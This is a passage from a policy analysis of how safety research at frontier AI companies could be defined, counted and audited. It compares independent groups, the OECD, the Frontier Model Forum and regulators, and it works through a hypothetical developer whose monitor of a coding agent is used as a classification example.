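When the Network published its areas of consensus in February 2026, NIST announced that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. NIST also credited CAISI with founding the Network and said the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The July guidance often relies on NIST's draft, which supports that last claim.

Other members presumably defend their interests too, and the American statement is at least open about it. But most frontier developers are in the United States, and they would have little reason to use a strict definition if the other nine members adopted it and CAISI ignored it. The other members would therefore be under pressure to accept whatever CAISI could support.

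CAISI's focus areas favour security, so an American draft might leave out alignment research. The UK institute has also moved towards security, but it does alignment research and runs a fund for it, so it would have good reason to insist on a separate category for it. Canada and Australia back the same fund and might well support that category.

China is the most important country missing from the Network. India is not a member either, although the Network's members met at the AI summit there in February 2026, and no member comes from Latin America or the Middle East. China and India can both vote in SC 42. The Network, by contrast, would be asking Chinese developers to accept definitions from a group in which CAISI says it wants to counter authoritarian influence. DeepSeek or Alibaba could still fill in the form, but they would have little reason to.

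The members could reduce this problem without admitting anyone new. In their 2024 mission statement, they promised to engage countries in all regions, and scientists from non-member governments attended the first meeting. The Network could publish a draft taxonomy, invite comments from any government or company, and reply publicly. Chinese developers might still refuse to report, but they would have had a chance to object to a category before the members adopted it.

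## Could an independent group maintain it, or several bodies divide the work?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has already asked AI companies, including Chinese ones, how many people work on safety. It grades leading developers twice a year, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. It didn't need a government or trade association to approve the questions, and it publishes each company's answers under that company's name.

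### What companies said about their safety teams

The staffing question covers teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". Companies should give each team's name, mission and approximate number of technical staff in full-time equivalents, counting each person once, under their main team. They should also distinguish immediate product safety (such as training from human feedback and blocking jailbreaks) from forward-looking research such as interpretability.

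In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published answers from three companies. xAI listed one team of three and another of one. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, said the matter was confidential. OpenAI said it had several teams but gave no numbers.

The Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine companies on 20 April for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had replied for both 2025 editions. Only Z.ai gave its number of safety staff ("10+"). OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four areas "and more", and Meta named its teams. Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank.

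| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30, across three teams | 10+, in one "Safety Center" |
| xAI | Three and one, in two teams | No number | No reply to the survey |
| OpenAI | Several teams, no number | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |

Z.ai's figures show why nobody can add these answers up, or even use them to follow one company over time. In its December answer to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, and much of it improves the product. In 2026 Z.ai counted only a centre for product safety, so the two answers don't show whether its safety staff grew or shrank.

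Adding xAI's four people to Z.ai's "10+" would combine figures from different years for different kinds of work. xAI's team of three did both forward-looking research and product safety, and the form has no place to report them separately. It also doesn't ask for a company's total research staff, so readers can't use the answers to calculate the percentage working on safety. The invented developer from the first section could report 60 people by counting only alignment and interpretability researchers, or 200 by including those working on misuse filters and on training from human feedback.

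The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It would also benefit from a statistician's review, since the 2026 edition appears to print an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenAI's column.

The question is still better than any in the OECD's questionnaire, because it specifies a unit and rules out counting anyone twice. The institute could easily improve it by asking for total research staff and a separate number for each kind of safety work.

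### A list that Chinese and American researchers helped write

A new independent group wouldn't have to write its categories from nothing. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities
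- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification
- **Control:** monitoring systems after their creation and intervening where necessary, along with research on how society can withstand the effects of AI

A planning committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other sources. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The final text came out on 8 May, after several rounds of comments. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director took part, as did people from the OECD, the EU AI Office and several of the Network's institutes.

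That is a wider group than most of the six candidates could bring together, and it worked fast. But everyone contributed as an individual, so no company or government is committed to the categories. Agreement was also easier because nobody had to report a figure afterwards.

Song and colleagues didn't try to write counting rules. They explain that their areas overlap, and they don't claim that their definitions are better than others. One of their examples is a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter's area depends on whether the "system" means the language model alone or the model and filter together. The example is meant to show the overlap between development and control, but they name development and risk assessment, apparently by mistake.

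As with the Forum's double labels, the overlap could cause the invented developer's 50 filter staff to be counted as 100 in a spending return. The consensus covers only research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", which leaves unclear whether research that does both should count. To use it for counting, someone would have to add a unit, a rule that assigns each hour to one category, and a test for such research.

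### Funding, permanence and advocacy

An independent maintainer would need money that doesn't come from the companies it rules on. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute show that groups with both this independence and the right expertise may be hard to find. OpenAI listed four private organisations that test its models as free of governance ties, but only one of them, the non-profit METR, as also free of financial ties and material commercial dependency. OpenAI also gives its outside testers credits to use its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments never depend on their conclusions.

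Such payments are reasonable for testing, which costs money. They would be much harder to defend if the organisation receiving them also decided whether the payer's largest safety team counted as safety work. Charities could fund the work instead, preferably through multi-year grants, so that one donor couldn't punish an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing its funding.

Money doesn't guarantee enough people, either. According to OpenAI, METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because of limited capacity.

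A bigger weakness is that an independent group may not last. For its indicator on technical safety research, the Future of Life Institute draws on AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman. The site's last update before the 2026 index was in September 2025, so the institute had to add the newer research itself. A taxonomy without a maintainer would leave each company to interpret new kinds of work as it liked, which is a more serious problem than an out-of-date tracker.

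People who have worked inside the companies are willing to set up standards groups. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards. Fortune (2026) quoted him calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". This is a sensible policy position for a safety expert, but a company that disagreed with it could question Guidelight's neutrality on a disputed category.

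The Future of Life Institute has a stronger form of the same problem. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The effect on grades may be small, because a panel of seven outside experts decides how much weight to give each indicator. But a developer that rejects the statement would have grounds to object if the institute also decided what counted as safety work.

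The three companies that got an F in 2026 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not reply to the survey. They may not have replied because they expected poor grades. Not replying may also have lowered their grades, since replying is an indicator and gives the panel more evidence. Either way, a voluntary survey by a critic tends to lack answers from the companies it criticises most.

An advocacy group would probably be biased in the opposite direction from the Forum. Developers gain from a broad definition of safety work, while a group campaigning for stricter rules gains from a narrow one that makes companies look careless. An independent maintainer could reduce this risk if it had its own board, stayed out of policy campaigns, and required its experts to declare their public positions as well as their income. It couldn't avoid the problem entirely, because the field is small. At least four of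 the seven experts who graded the companies also contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

### Which tasks could sit apart?

No independent group seems able to do all five tasks, but a single group might not have to. One group of researchers who follow the field should both write and revise the taxonomy. The same group should rule on doubtful cases, because a run of similar cases usually means that a definition needs changing.

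Collecting figures requires a form, a deadline and either legal power or a working relationship with the companies, but the people doing it don't need to understand interpretability. Auditors checking the figures need access to project records, and ideally they didn't write the definitions and have no stake in defending them. If different groups do these tasks, an auditor may read a category differently from the people who wrote it, so auditors should send unclear cases to the same panel that answers companies' questions.

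The most relevant recent example of outside checking is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

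This compromise is reasonable for a risk assessment but would work less well for a taxonomy. Under these terms, a checker could confirm a company's percentage while the company blacked out the reasons for every doubtful classification, so other companies couldn't apply the same reasoning to their own projects. The contract would have to bar the company from redacting the percentages or the reasons for each ruling, while still letting it hide how a project works.

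Anthropic has also shown that a company can produce a figure that a checker could examine. In *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed publishing how it allocates computing power, among other measures, and gave its first figures. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic made this estimate itself, using its own definition, and a single week could be unusual if a large training run was under way.

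Still, at least one developer will publish a figure as modest as 6% without being forced to. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could check the safety share too, if someone gave them a definition that other developers also used.

### Official surveys and company filings

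In the United States, the Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation together run the main survey of business research, which companies must answer by law. It is unclear whether the survey separates AI from other research, but even a total for AI wouldn't help much because it would combine safety with capabilities. The survey would need extra lines like those suggested for the OECD's form.

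Such surveys also keep each company's answers confidential, and with so few frontier developers, the Census Bureau might have to suppress even the industry total for alignment research. Statistical offices would be more useful as advisers on the form, and they could test it on companies to find out which questions people misunderstand.

Securities regulators have the opposite strength, because company filings are public and name the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, would be an obvious place to look for a safety budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, listed ten main points from a close reading, including $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. None of the ten is an amount for safety. The filing may still contain one, but if so, it wasn't prominent enough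 for a writer who follows AI safety closely to list it.

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, a company may have different incentives in a filing than in a press release. Some investors may see a large safety budget as money that could have gone into products, while the public may find it reassuring. A shared definition would make it harder for a company to give each audience a different figure.

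A regulator can accept a filing without checking its contents. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission hasn't "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Companies are careful because investors can sue over a materially false statement. The threat of a lawsuit could deter a company from inventing a headcount, but it would do little to prevent a generous reading of "safety", which the company could defend as an opinion unless the filing used an agreed taxonomy.

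Financial filings could provide a reliable denominator for the percentages, because US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense and auditors check the accounts. This would work best for a company like Anthropic that does little besides AI. Google's parent company and Microsoft spend research money on many other things, and a developer that hasn't sold shares to the public may not have to file.

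### If researchers draft and the OECD collects

A single disputed project makes it easier to compare the two most plausible ways to divide the work. Suppose 20 of the invented developer's 60 alignment and interpretability researchers are building a monitor, an AI model that reads a coding agent's planned actions and stops the agent if they depart from the user's instructions. (OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses a monitor to review its internal coding agents and raise alerts.) The document approving the project gives two reasons: to catch an agent that tries to sabotage research, and to persuade banks to buy the coding agent.

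In the first design, a panel of independent researchers would begin with the three Singapore areas, which place the monitor under control and have no separate category for dual-use research. The panel would add that category and adopt the rule suggested for the OECD's form, under which a project is dual-use if its approval document gives both a product reason and a safety reason. Panel members who receive grants from developers might resist the rule, while campaigners might want to exclude every project with a product use. Publishing each member's funding and vote would let outsiders see whether either group was influencing the result.

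The OECD would have to adopt the text. A single government could block it in a formal vote. If the OECD used its informal task force, the companies on it could ask for a small change, from "a product reason" to "mainly a product reason". That change would move the monitor back to the alignment line before anyone had filled in a form. The OECD could prevent this by agreeing in advance to accept or reject the panel's text without editing it.

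Suppose the OECD accepts the text unchanged. The developer isn't sure whether one sentence about banks counts as a product reason, so it asks. The OECD has no staff assigned to rule on such questions, and the researchers have returned to their universities, so the case could stall for months. With a small paid secretariat, the panel could answer within four weeks and publish the ruling without naming the company. In this example, the panel decides that the project is dual-use, so the developer's alignment share falls from 6% to 4% and its dual-use share rises from 9% to 11%.

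An auditor then includes the monitor in a sample of projects, reads the time records and talks to the team. The auditor finds that six of the 20 people spent the year making the coding agent faster for customers. Their work belongs under capabilities, so the dual-use share drops to 10.4% and the "all other research" line rises from 70% to 70.6%. The OECD publishes the corrected figures, the auditor's name and the number of projects sampled.

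The auditor is the easiest person to capture in this design. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for one who rarely reclassifies anybody. It would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and the OECD assigned the auditors. But the OECD couldn't make developers take part, and a company unhappy with a figure of 4% could leave the question blank the following year.

### If the Forum drafts and a regulator requires the figures

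In the second design, the companies go first. The Forum's members might propose counting a project as alignment research if safety is one of its purposes. All 20 people working on the monitor would still count towards alignment, and the 90 who train models from human feedback could count too. The developer would then report 15% for alignment, the same as the second developer in the first section, whose 15% is all alignment and interpretability.

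A public body, perhaps NIST, would have to approve the draft. In this example, it rejects the first draft, and the Forum submits a second that classifies each project by its main purpose. That change puts training from human feedback on the dual-use line but leaves the monitor under alignment. By then the reporting year is about to start. NIST could demand a third draft, but it would be under pressure to accept the second, even if nobody had lobbied it.

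A veto lets NIST choose only among the texts that companies are willing to write. NIST would be in a stronger position if it could amend the draft, or if a definition by independent researchers took effect automatically whenever the Forum's second attempt failed.

A regulator would then require companies to use the approved text. The AI Office could justify asking about the monitor, because the EU's Code of Practice covers loss of control. The developer reports 6% for alignment. If officials also request time records, they find the six people who were working on speed and correct the figure to 5.4%. The other 14 are still counted under alignment, because the approval document puts safety first and the developer has followed the rule.

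This design could also stall. The developer could argue in court that the Commission is asking for more than it needs to assess compliance. If an American agency approves the definitions and a European regulator enforces them, a new US administration could change a category that the Commission still uses.

The last obstacle is that EU confidentiality rules might let the regulator publish only a median, in which case readers would not see individual figures such as the 5.4%. The regulator itself would have a figure for every developer it covers, including ones that would ignore an OECD form. The Commission could ask companies to agree to have their percentages published before the first returns come in, when none of them has yet seen how it compares with its rivals.
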